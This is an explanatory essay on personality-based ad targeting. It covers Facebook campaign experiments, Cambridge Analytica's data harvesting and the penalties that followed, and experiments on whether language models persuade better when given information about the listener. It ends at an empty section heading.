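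Later research shows that this happens routinely. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers on Meta's platforms compared two or more versions of a campaign and found, as they expected, that the versions reached clearly different audiences. They found no meaningful imbalance between the groups in 3,204 tests that compared people who could be shown a campaign with a randomly chosen group who could not. Braun and Schwartz (2024) likewise warn that when an advertiser uses a platform's tools to compare two advertisements, the result mixes the effect of the content with the effect of the platform's targeting.

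Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, separated the effect of Meta's software from the effect of an advertisement's visible text in a live campaign. They compared an ordinary advertisement with a version that included text aimed at women. In a third version, Meta's software received the text for women but users saw the ordinary advertisement. Since users saw the same thing in this version and the ordinary one, any difference between the two must come from the software. The software raised women's share of the audience by 2.07 percentage points, while the visible text lowered it by 0.68 points. An ordinary comparison of two advertisements would have shown a rise of only 1.39 points, understating the software's effect by about a third.

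Matz and her co-authors replied to the 2018 letter that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their original paper offers some support for this, since the results held up when they adjusted for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender as well. However, these adjustments can't correct for things that Facebook knows and the researchers don't, such as who has recently been looking at lipstick.

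The pattern of sales is better evidence for their side. Each kind of advertisement sold more than the other in the audience it was written for. If Facebook had simply found keener shoppers for the introvert advertisements, those would have sold more in both audiences. To produce the actual pattern without any effect from the wording, Facebook's software would have had to find keener shoppers for the introvert advertisements among introverts and for the extravert advertisements among extraverts. It may have done some of this, because it learns from early responses, and an advertisement that suits part of an audience gives it more to learn from. But then matching would have had some real effect, which the software made look bigger.

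A made-up example shows roughly how much Facebook's delivery would have to change the audience to raise sales by 54% on its own. Suppose 5% of an audience are keen shoppers, who are ten times as likely to buy as everyone else. Keen shoppers would have to make up nearly 14% of those who saw the matched advertisements, which is a large increase. A rise from 5% to 7%, about as big as the shift Pal and Susarla measured for women, would raise sales by 12%.

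The matched advertisements sold more even if the objection is correct, but the objection undermines the conclusion that the same woman would have been more likely to buy after seeing a matched advertisement than a mismatched one. The reply makes it hard to believe that delivery explains the whole gap in the beauty campaign, but nobody can tell from these data how much of the gap it does explain.

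A seller still needs to know whether the buyers would have bought anyway, even though Facebook's software will also choose the audience in any real campaign. The 2017 campaigns can't show this because they had no group that saw no advertisement. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) compared randomised trials of 15 American campaigns on Facebook with estimates made without randomisation. The non-randomised methods made the advertisements look more effective than they were, and in half of the studies the estimated rise in purchases was off by a factor of three.

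### Better than what?

The beauty campaign compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, a comparison that would be relevant to few sellers even if it were perfectly randomised. A shop that doesn't match its advertisements to personality will normally show everybody the best one it has, rather than deliberately show introverts the wrong one. Matched messages should therefore be compared with a *generic message*, meaning the best available one written without information about the recipient. Comparing them with mismatched messages overstates the benefit of matching, because the difference includes the harm done by the wrong message as well as the good done by the right one.

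The figures from the beauty campaign allow a rough version of the fairer comparison. If the retailer had shown everyone the introvert advertisements, which did better overall, it would have made 13.6 sales per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matching. The gain from matching shrinks from 54% to about 11%, or from five extra sales per 100,000 people to one and a half. Most of the original gap came from how badly the extrovert advertisements did with introverts.

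Even the 11% is uncertain. It rests entirely on the extraverted audience, where the two kinds of advertisement led to 117 and 90 sales. If both kinds sold equally well to extraverts, a gap at least this big would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Facebook's delivery could also create a gap of roughly this size, as in the example above. And the retailer might have had a generic advertisement that worked better than either.

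In the crossword campaign, showing everyone the advertisement written for conventional people would have brought about 670 installs per 100,000, compared with about 630 from matching, given the campaign's mix of people. Conventional people installed the app far more often after seeing that advertisement (956 per 100,000) than after seeing the one written for people high in openness (415). People high in openness also installed it slightly more often after seeing the conventional advertisement (537) than after seeing their own (478), though chance could easily explain this difference. Matching did better on clicks, but the company presumably wanted installs.

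Only the puzzle game campaign compared tailored text with a message the company was already using, and the tailored text brought 15% more installs. Since that campaign had a single audience, the tailored text may just have been better written. It was aimed at introverts, but many other people would also like to wind down after a hard day. Matz and colleagues point to additional analyses suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation, but the campaign alone cannot show how much of the gain came from matching the text to personality.

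Psychologists have run many experiments on matching outside advertising platforms. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) gathered 702 of them, with 5,251 effect estimates. The messages were matched to people's motivations, such as their goals, needs and values, which is a wider category than personality traits. The case for matching therefore does not depend on one set of Facebook campaigns.

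Many of these experiments have the same problem with their comparison, though. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, three members of the same team, write in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (2025) that studies commonly confuse the benefit of matching with the cost of mismatching. In two experiments with American adults, they showed that a mismatched message can reduce persuasion. Pooling hundreds of studies makes the average more precise, but it can't remove a flaw they share.

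The measured effect of matching can be several times larger or smaller depending on the comparison. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had people rate how persuasive they found political advertisements that fitted their personality to varying degrees. They then simulated showing better-fitting advertisements to 100,000 people. Going from a typical degree of mismatch to none moved 2,490 people past the midpoint of the rating scale. Going from the worst possible match to the best moved 11,405, more than four times as many. Both figures are much larger than anything in the Facebook sales data, mainly because calling an advertisement persuasive is much easier than buying something.

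Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a pop-up warning would protect people from political advertisements tailored to their personality. In three studies the tailored advertisements kept an advantage despite the warning, which suggests that disclosure alone will not solve the problem. However, the advantage was again over mismatched messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also compared targeted messages with the best generic message and found that the targeted messages were not more persuasive.

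### When targeting beats the best single message

But targeting can beat a good generic message. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a test by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) that resembles what a careful political campaign would do. In the first phase, more than 23,000 Americans either watched one of many video advertisements for a policy or, in a control group, read only basic information about it. The policy was either an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, or a universal basic income. The results showed which advertisement worked best overall and which worked best with particular kinds of people.

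In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the best overall advertisement, a randomly chosen one, or one that a computer model picked for people like them. A control group again saw only the basic information. The model used one to four facts about each person, such as party, age, ideology and moral values.

Targeting people by a single fact about them could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. If the best single advertisement raised support for a policy by three percentage points, the targeted ones would raise it by about five. Using more facts added nothing, probably because a campaign can already infer a good deal about someone's ideology and values from their party, and because dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each group to learn from.

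Tappin and colleagues started with finished advertisements and measured who responded to which, whereas the designers of the beauty campaign read descriptions of introverts and wrote something they thought introverts would like. Their method is closer to the coat shop's, except that the model learned from groups instead of from one customer's repeated visits. It might select an advertisement for Republicans that nobody would have thought of as Republican. Such a test would have helped the designers of the crossword advertisements by showing that people high in openness had no particular liking for the one written for them.

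The result also has limits. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that targeting often seems to be a good idea, but that "it's clearly not mind control". The advantage differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a further experiment on a less common type of campaign. Participants were taking a survey, so they watched advertisements that many would have skipped at home.

Targeting helps most when different people respond best to different messages. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political scientists have consistently found the effects of political advertisements to be small and much the same across people, which leaves little room for matching to help. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded from a field experiment on real digital advertising that even a large campaign in a presidential election probably has only modest effects on who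 turns out to vote. Even if targeting made a very small effect 70% larger, the effect would still be small.

### What a small effect is worth

Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting is "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". The scale matters because the effect on any one person is small. In the beauty campaign, a woman's chance of buying was about 1 in 10,200 with mismatched advertisements and 1 in 6,600 with matched ones, so she almost certainly bought nothing either way. Over a million women, the difference comes to about 53 more sales.

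The evidence supports a much smaller gain, and possibly none, when matched advertisements are compared with the best single advertisement. The beauty campaign suggests about 15 extra sales per million people. Each sale seems to have brought in about £33 of profit, based on the costs and returns in the paper, so matching would be worth roughly £500 per million people reached. That might not cover the cost of designing a second set of advertisements, but a seller who reached 100 million people would make about £50,000 from the same designs. The gain could be larger for a product that people buy more readily. The puzzle game's advantage over its standard text, if real, amounted to 500 installs per million people.

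Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2017), in *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter*, argue that small effects can be valuable if they are reliable. But showing that a small effect is reliable requires a very large sample. A randomised test would need about ten million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the beauty campaign's possible gain of 15 sales per million, whereas the whole campaign reached three million people.

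Rand also points out that a company such as Facebook can see whether you bought the product and use this to improve its targeting, while a political campaign rarely finds out whether an advertisement changed your vote. A seller with enough customers can therefore discover small differences between people and keep only the matches that work. A small shop might have too few customers to tell whether matching its advertisements to personality makes any difference.

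## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did it work?

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy founded in December 2013, belonged to the same group as a British company, SCL Elections, and Alexander Nix ran both. The consultancy told American campaigns that it could fit messages to voters' personalities. Campaigns have trouble checking such claims because they rarely find out whether an advertisement changed a vote.

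The fullest accounts of Cambridge Analytica come from two regulators. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data before sending Parliament its conclusions (ICO, 2020), which are the best guide to what the firm had built. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, ruled against the firm in 2019. *Opinion of the Commission*, by Commissioner Noah Phillips, explains that decision. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by the time of the ruling and offered no defence, so the FTC accepted its own lawyers' allegations as fact without a trial.

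### The quiz

Nix and his colleagues had heard about the research on predicting personality from Facebook Likes, and in early 2014 they contacted academics at the University of Cambridge. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there, was willing to go into business with them and already had an app registered with Facebook.

The app was valuable because it predated a change in Facebook's rules. When someone logged in to an app through Facebook, its developer could also collect data about their friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings to prevent it. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan asked to keep his access for longer, saying he needed it for research. Facebook refused but left the app running for the rest of the extra year, and he used the time to collect data for commercial purposes.

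Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL Elections on 4 June 2014. GSR would collect Facebook profiles in eleven states, estimate people's personalities, match the results to voter records and send them to SCL. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid all the costs, more than $500,000. They also added their own survey questions, including some on national security for one of their American clients.

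That summer, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars. During the survey, Kogan's app asked for access to their Facebook data, and at first half of them refused. Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan then added a promise: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app downloaded each person's Facebook User ID, a permanent identifier that leads to their profile, along with their gender, birth date, city, list of friends and Likes. It also collected their friends' names and most of the same data about them.

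Participants' survey answers and Likes let Kogan score their friends' personalities from Likes alone. Phillips writes that Kogan generally wanted at least ten Likes to trust a score. To connect the scored Facebook accounts to voters, GSR looked for each person in the voter records by name, birth date and location.

Phillips puts the numbers at 250,000 to 270,000 American users of the app and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, from about 300,000 users. The data Cambridge Analytica received eventually covered about 30 million registered American voters, though people often quote 87 million as the number it profiled. The data cost the firm a little over $500,000, or about two cents per voter.

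### From the campaigns to the collapse

The first deliveries, in autumn 2014, covered 2.1 million voters. SCL was already working on that year's midterm elections and had hired a Canadian company, AggregateIQ, to build software for ordinary campaign work such as door-knocking and phone calls. AggregateIQ also placed online advertisements for SCL's clients. In 2015 GSR extended its data to the other 39 states and handed over the Facebook data it had used to fit its predictive models.

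Cambridge Analytica then worked for Senator Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination and, after Cruz dropped out, for Donald Trump's campaign. Federal spending records show that each campaign paid the firm nearly $6 million. In December 2015, the Guardian reported that Cruz's campaign was using psychological data taken from Facebook users. Facebook told Kogan and the firm to delete the data.

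SCL staff searched the servers and deleted data in early 2016. They deleted more in April 2017, around the time Nix certified to Facebook in writing that everything was gone. The ICO found signs that staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked. Phillips writes that other people or companies still held the data, or models built from it, in 2019.

The story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, who had worked for SCL, described the project to the Observer and the New York Times. Channel 4 News in Britain then broadcast secretly filmed meetings in which Nix talked about trapping politicians with bribes and sex workers. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018.

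### What it claimed and what it had built

Nix gave the clearest version of the sales pitch in a talk in New York in September 2016. He said his firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States, and he used gun rights as an example. Neurotic, conscientious voters would see a picture of a burglar's hand breaking a window. Voters who were agreeable and less open to new things would see a man and a boy out shooting together, because they care about tradition and family. He presented no evidence that either picture changed anyone's mind.

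The firm's marketing also claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. Investigators had no complete list of the firm's data, but they found a partial one from September 2015. These were its main collections on individual voters:

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer records from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
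| Likes from Facebook | 570 | 30 million |
| Consumer records from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five collections, and each of them would have had about 4,130 data points. Only ten of those points came from the psychographic inventories. Most of the rest was the kind of information any campaign with enough money could buy.

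The firm's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts downloaded free, widely used software for finding patterns in data, tried various standard models and kept whichever gave the most accurate predictions. The ICO considered this normal practice among data scientists and saw no sign that the firm had developed its own technology.

The models had some success at predicting things about the people whose data was used to build them. This is a poor test, because a model can learn chance patterns in its data that don't hold for other people. The ICO judged that accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Even the academic predictions from Likes were only a rough guide to any one person. Internal SCL messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public statements.

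Cambridge Analytica added GSR's data to records that already held names, addresses and commercial information, so a voter's record could include a personality estimate along with scores for how often they voted and how likely they were to be a Republican. The firm also used Likes of pages on subjects such as gay rights, the Bible and the National Rifle Association to predict partisanship, and it grouped similar voters as possible audiences for advertising. A campaign could make good use of much of this without looking at the personality scores, but that would be microtargeting rather than psychographic targeting.

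### The Brexit referendum

Many people also suspected Cambridge Analytica of helping to bring about Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. The ICO concluded that the data the firm got from GSR could not have played a part, because it was about American voters. SCL and GSR had apparently planned similar work on British voters in 2014 but did not go ahead.

The firm had some contact with the Leave side. The ICO says in the body of its letter that the firm's involvement went no further than early enquiries about data from the anti-EU party UKIP. But in an annex, the ICO says the firm appeared to do a limited amount of work for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing UKIP's membership data.

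AggregateIQ's role in the referendum was much larger, since it ran Facebook advertising for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. Vote Leave gave it personal data, which AggregateIQ used to create "lookalike audiences", a standard Facebook feature that finds users who resemble the people on a list. The ICO found no evidence that AggregateIQ had passed data between the Leave campaigns it worked for, apart from a clerical mistake corrected the next day.

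### Did it change votes?

Nobody knows how many votes the firm changed, if any. Finding out would have required a randomised trial. The investigators examined whether companies had broken the law and did not try to estimate the effect on votes. The ICO could not even establish whether any particular part of a campaign had used GSR's data. It wrote only that it "suspected" the data had been used in the 2016 presidential election.

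Despite that word, people have read the letter as they please. Supporters of Brexit took it as vindication. Ian Lucas, a former MP, objected in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020) that the ICO had confirmed that unlawfully obtained Facebook data helped Trump's campaign, which goes further than the letter does. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated interference in the 2016 election, admitted that it never obtained the firm's internal communications because the British authorities had already seized them. Kevin Brennan, another MP, quoted this admission to the Information Commissioner at a House of Commons hearing.

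Much of the belief that the firm mattered comes from two former employees. Wylie told the Observer that the firm had built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". Brittany Kaiser, who had helped to sell the firm's services, said in the 2019 documentary *The Great Hack* that it put most of its effort into "persuadables", the voters whose minds it thought it could change. But Wylie left in 2014, so he could describe how the project began but not what the Trump campaign did with it. Kaiser knew what the firm promised its clients, but that doesn't show what its advertisements achieved.

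In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a database of nearly 200 million Americans from the 2016 Trump campaign, which Cambridge Analytica staff had worked on. The journalists counted 3.5 million Black Americans in a category labelled "Deterrence" and concluded that the campaign had hoped these people would not vote. Brad Parscale, who ran the campaign's digital operation, had earlier said he was almost certain that it had not aimed any advertising at African Americans.

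The label is good evidence of what someone wanted, but it does not show that any message kept people from voting. Turnout among Black Americans did fall, from about 67% in 2012 to about 60% in 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. A campaign could also draw up such a list from race, party and voting history alone. If the deterrence worked, that would be serious, but it would tell us little about psychographic targeting.

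Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million, and he would have lost the presidency without those states. The firm's critics can therefore also argue that a tiny effect there could have decided the election. But the same is true of anything that might have moved a few votes in those states, including where the candidates chose to campaign, and the narrow margin is not evidence that the advertisements moved any.

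The sceptics have better evidence about the personality scores. In March 2017, a year before the scandal, the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica executives conceded they never used psychographics for Trump. It also reported that in one test for Cruz, more than half of the Oklahoma voters the firm had identified as his supporters preferred someone else. Cruz's campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. The executives had some reason to play down their methods by then, but their account fits the doubts the ICO later found among the firm's staff.

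It also fits the field evidence on matched advertisements, where any gain over the best single message is small and uncertain. Voters are harder to persuade than shoppers, and the firm's scores were probably less accurate than its clients believed. The personality targeting most likely changed few votes or none. The Trump campaign could still have benefited from the firm's other work, such as well-placed advertising that had nothing to do with personality.

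### What the penalties were for

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, has paid far more than anyone at Cambridge Analytica. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, lists several settlements that attracted little attention, and the table combines them with the better-known cases. A settlement usually doesn't establish whether the accusations are true, so for settled cases the last column describes the accusations.

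| Year | Who | Outcome | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Facebook | £500,000 fine from the ICO, paid in 2019 | How apps obtained users' data |
| 2019 | SCL Elections | £18,000 fine | Disobeying an order to deal properly with a man's request for his data |
| 2019 | Facebook | $5 billion penalty in a settlement with the FTC | Misleading users about their control over their data |
| 2019 | Facebook | $100 million settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading disclosures about the risk that others would misuse its data |
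| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan | FTC orders, including deletion of data | Misleading people in order to obtain data |
| 2020 | Nix | Seven-year ban from running companies | Offering clients unethical services |
| 2022 | Facebook | $725 million settlement with users | Sharing users' data with other companies |
| 2025 | Meta's directors | $190 million settlement with shareholders | How they ran the company, including how they settled with the FTC |
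| 2026 | Meta | $459.3 million settlement with 46 states and two territories | State claims arising from the scandal |
| 2026 | Meta | $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, which Meta plans to appeal | Misleading statements about privacy and about policing harmful posts |

Some cases continue. The District of Columbia is still suing, and so are shareholders in California.

New Mexico's penalty is five times the next largest, but its connection with profiling is indirect. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the jury considered 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives and found 26 wilfully deceptive. Nine of those were about Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica. According to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026), one issue was what Facebook had told the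 public about its search for other apps that had taken users' data.

The jury counted about one violation per New Mexico resident for statements in major news outlets, and used an estimate of the state's Facebook users for statements through Meta's own channels. This produced 43,899,720 violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion (Stan, 2026, *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*). Meta's lawyers objected that the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements or been harmed by them. Its chief legal officer told ABC News that the state was trying to impose a tax on speech (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026).

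None of these penalties was for estimating people's personalities as such, or for sending them messages based on the estimates, though two came fairly close. SCL's fine began with David Carroll, an American professor who wanted to see what data the firm held on him. According to the ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*, the regulator ordered SCL to deal properly with his request. SCL's offence was therefore keeping Carroll from seeing his own profile, and it might have avoided the fine by showing it to him. Nix's ban came closest to penalising the messages. The Insolvency Service, the British agency that brought the case, listed bribery stings and campaigns to discourage people from voting among the unethical services that Nix had let his companies offer. It did not have to prove that the companies had provided any of them.

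The FTC ordered Nix and Kogan to destroy the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it, including the models, but only because of how the firm had obtained the data. Phillips notes that the FTC charged Cambridge Analytica only with deception, although the law also prohibits unfair practices. The charge about the app concerned the false promise made to its users. More than 99% of the people whose data the app took were friends of those users, and the app made them no promise because it never asked them anything.

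### Obtaining the data, and using it

If Kogan had told all of those people that a political consultancy would use their Likes to estimate their personalities, and had collected data only from those who agreed, he and the firm would have avoided most of the wrongs that regulators established against them. Some people would still object to the project, for instance because they think a campaign should try to convince voters rather than look for their fears.

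Suppose Kogan had deceived everyone exactly as he did, but had used the data only to count how many Americans liked each band. The promise would have been just as false, but the scandal would surely have been much smaller, because few people would have felt that a stranger was trying to work out how to influence them.

Much of the public anger, which some politicians shared, was about this second thing, and the penalties barely touched it. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), British MPs recommended extending privacy law to cover the models companies use to draw inferences about people, as well as the personal data that goes into them. The case gave them a reason to ask whether such modelling is wrong in itself, but it could not settle the question, because Cambridge Analytica had built its profiles from data obtained by deceit. Someone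 who feels wronged by the affair may therefore find it hard to tell whether they object to the deceit or to the modelling.

### If the targeting never worked

If Cambridge Analytica changed no votes, it may have manipulated nobody, but the worry about it could still be justified. To say that someone manipulated you into staying at home on election day implies that you did stay at home, at least partly because of what they did. If the firm's messages had no such effect, it did not manipulate voters in this sense.

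But a person can try to manipulate you and fail. Imagine that a campaign's software marks you as anxious and shows you Nix's burglar, although there have been no break-ins near you for years. The attempt might fail because you are actually calm, because you are afraid of something else, or because you see what the campaign is doing and laugh. Your vote stays the same, but the campaign still tried to frighten you into agreeing with it. You could reasonably resent that, just as you could resent a friend who tried to make you feel guilty about something you hadn't done, even if you saw through it at once.

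Other complaints do depend on whether the campaign worked. If it failed, you can't say that it changed your vote, and the losing candidate can't blame it for their defeat. A practice that never works also does less damage, which matters to a government deciding what to regulate first. The law on deception already makes a similar distinction. Under the test Phillips applies, a false statement is unlawful if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC does not have to find anyone it misled.

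Whether there was an attempt to manipulate voters depends on what the people involved believed, because you can't try to do something by a method you know won't work. If Nix believed in his personality scores, he was offering to help campaigns play on voters' fears. If he privately thought they were useless, he was trying to fool his clients rather than voters. Those clients could still have been trying to manipulate voters, since they may have believed him. The ICO found doubts among the staff but did not establish what Nix himself thought.

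Success would not prove manipulation either. A campaign might use a profile to explain its tax policy clearly to the people most affected by it, and win them over because the policy is good for them. To judge the attempts, we would need to know what the messages said and why someone chose them for particular voters. The public record contains much less evidence about either than about how Cambridge Analytica got people's Likes, because investigators mostly followed the data rather than the advertisements.

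## Does a language model persuade better when it knows about the listener?

Cambridge Analytica's clients needed people to write a separate advertisement for each type of voter. A language model can write a new message for every voter in seconds, and it can reply when the voter disagrees. It also suits experiments well, because researchers can randomly decide whether the model gets information about the person it is addressing, keep everything else the same, and measure the difference.

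Psychologists use the term *personalised persuasion* for adapting a message to information about its individual recipient. Several experiments since 2024 have found that this makes language models more persuasive, but several others, including by far the largest, have found little or no benefit.

### Experiments that found an advantage

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write advertisements to suit different personalities. They ran seven tests with 1,788 people, using GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT. The instructions were short, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Extraverts and people high in openness generally preferred the advertisements written for them, while matching advertisements to agreeableness had no clear effect.

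Most of these tests compared advertisements written for different kinds of people, but the last one included a generic message. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, picked the trait on which each person was most unusual, and had ChatGPT write advertisements to suit it. One prompt for Nike trainers, for example, asked for an advertisement to suit someone "disorganized and careless". People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The gap was $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements. For the trainers there was no clear difference. All these amounts were hypothetical, since nobody had to pay.

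In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite British political advertisements from Facebook, one version for people high in openness and another for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's advertisements. The better ChatGPT's versions matched a person's openness, the more persuasive that person found them, but this effect was less than half as large as with the original advertisements. The effect for GPT-3's versions was even smaller and could have been due to chance.

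In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each spend about ten minutes in a live written debate against either another person or GPT-4. The debates covered questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. In half of the set-ups, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When that opponent was GPT-4, the researchers instructed it to use these facts to persuade.

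Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human debater without them 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 may have been the better debater even without the facts, so measuring their effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but in *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. On the corrected figures, GPT-4 with the facts would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. A figure of 50% would mean that the facts made no difference. Human debaters got no clear benefit from the same facts.

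### Experiments that found little or none

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about each recipient and had it write that person a message of about 200 words on a political issue. Messages based on correct facts raised agreement by 4.8 percentage points, messages based on incorrect facts by 3.1, and generic messages by 6.2. The average difference between personalised and generic messages could be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the generic messages' lead was too large to attribute to chance (11.9 points against 7.3). Using nine facts instead of one made no clear difference.

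*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial American issues. Neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and talking to a model moved them an average of about 9 points toward the side the model argued for.

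The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. Some models received the person's initial rating and the person's own explanation of it. Others had extra training on conversations that came with such details, along with facts such as age, gender and party. In the most elaborate version, a separate model with access to all this information scored possible replies, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. None of these methods added more than one point. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so personalisation probably did help a little. Other changes helped more:

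| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (a prediction) | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
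| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in the later training OpenAI gave them. That training affected persuasiveness about eight times as much as personal information did.

Some of the instructions given to the model in the experiment came from research on how people persuade each other. One was to recast an issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Another was to use *deep canvassing*, in which a campaigner listens without judging and swaps personal stories with a voter. Both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

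### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Models | What the model knew | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Personality, moral values or similar traits | Mostly mismatched messages, with generic ones in one test | Usually a gain, but for only one of two products against generic advertisements |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | About 1,600 for the rewritten advertisements | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Whether to write for high or low openness | Less well-matched messages | Small gain with ChatGPT |
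| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | GPT-4 | Six demographic and political facts | Human debaters, and GPT-4 without the facts | Clear gain over humans, uncertain gain over GPT-4 alone |
| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* | Thousands | GPT-4 | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Generic messages | No gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 19 models | Opinions, reasons and demographic facts | Models without this information | Gain of 0.43 points |

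As with the Facebook advertisements for beauty products, much of the apparent benefit of personalisation depends on the comparison. The benefit looks largest when researchers compare a personalised message with a badly fitting one or with a human debater, and smallest when they compare it with a message from the same model without information about the listener.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, chatbots tailored their political arguments to each person, and personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. In the fourth, some people got answers that were not personalised, and Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups.

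The kind of information may also matter. As Yazan and colleagues report, Teeny and Matz argue that a message fitted to your age or sex should not persuade you more if you don't care much about them. They would use personality or moral values instead. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their result did not rule this out. But the 2025 experiment gave some models people's own reasons for their opinions, which you would expect to be more useful in an argument than a personality score, and the gain was still under a point. None of these studies compared traits and demographic facts directly against the same generic message.

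Demographic facts can even mislead a model. If it is told only that you are a 60-year-old Republican, it may write for a typical one, and you may find the result stereotyped or off-putting. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest this as one explanation for their results. Another is that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it.

A model can also adapt to a listener during a conversation, without a profile. Suppose you tell a chatbot that you oppose a new bus lane because vans need to stop outside your shop. It can answer that a loading bay would solve the problem, even if it had no information about you beforehand. This may be why the 2025 experiment found so little benefit from information supplied in advance. A model that sends only a single message can't adapt this way, so a profile should matter more, though Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit even then.

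Some of the conflict may be statistical noise around a small benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that personalised messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than generic ones, plus or minus roughly 2.2 points. A true gain of half a point would fit both their data and the corrected debate results.

All these models are now old, especially GPT-4, and a newer one might draw a subtler picture of a person from the same facts. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each, which a better writer would avoid.

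### Newer tests of personalisation

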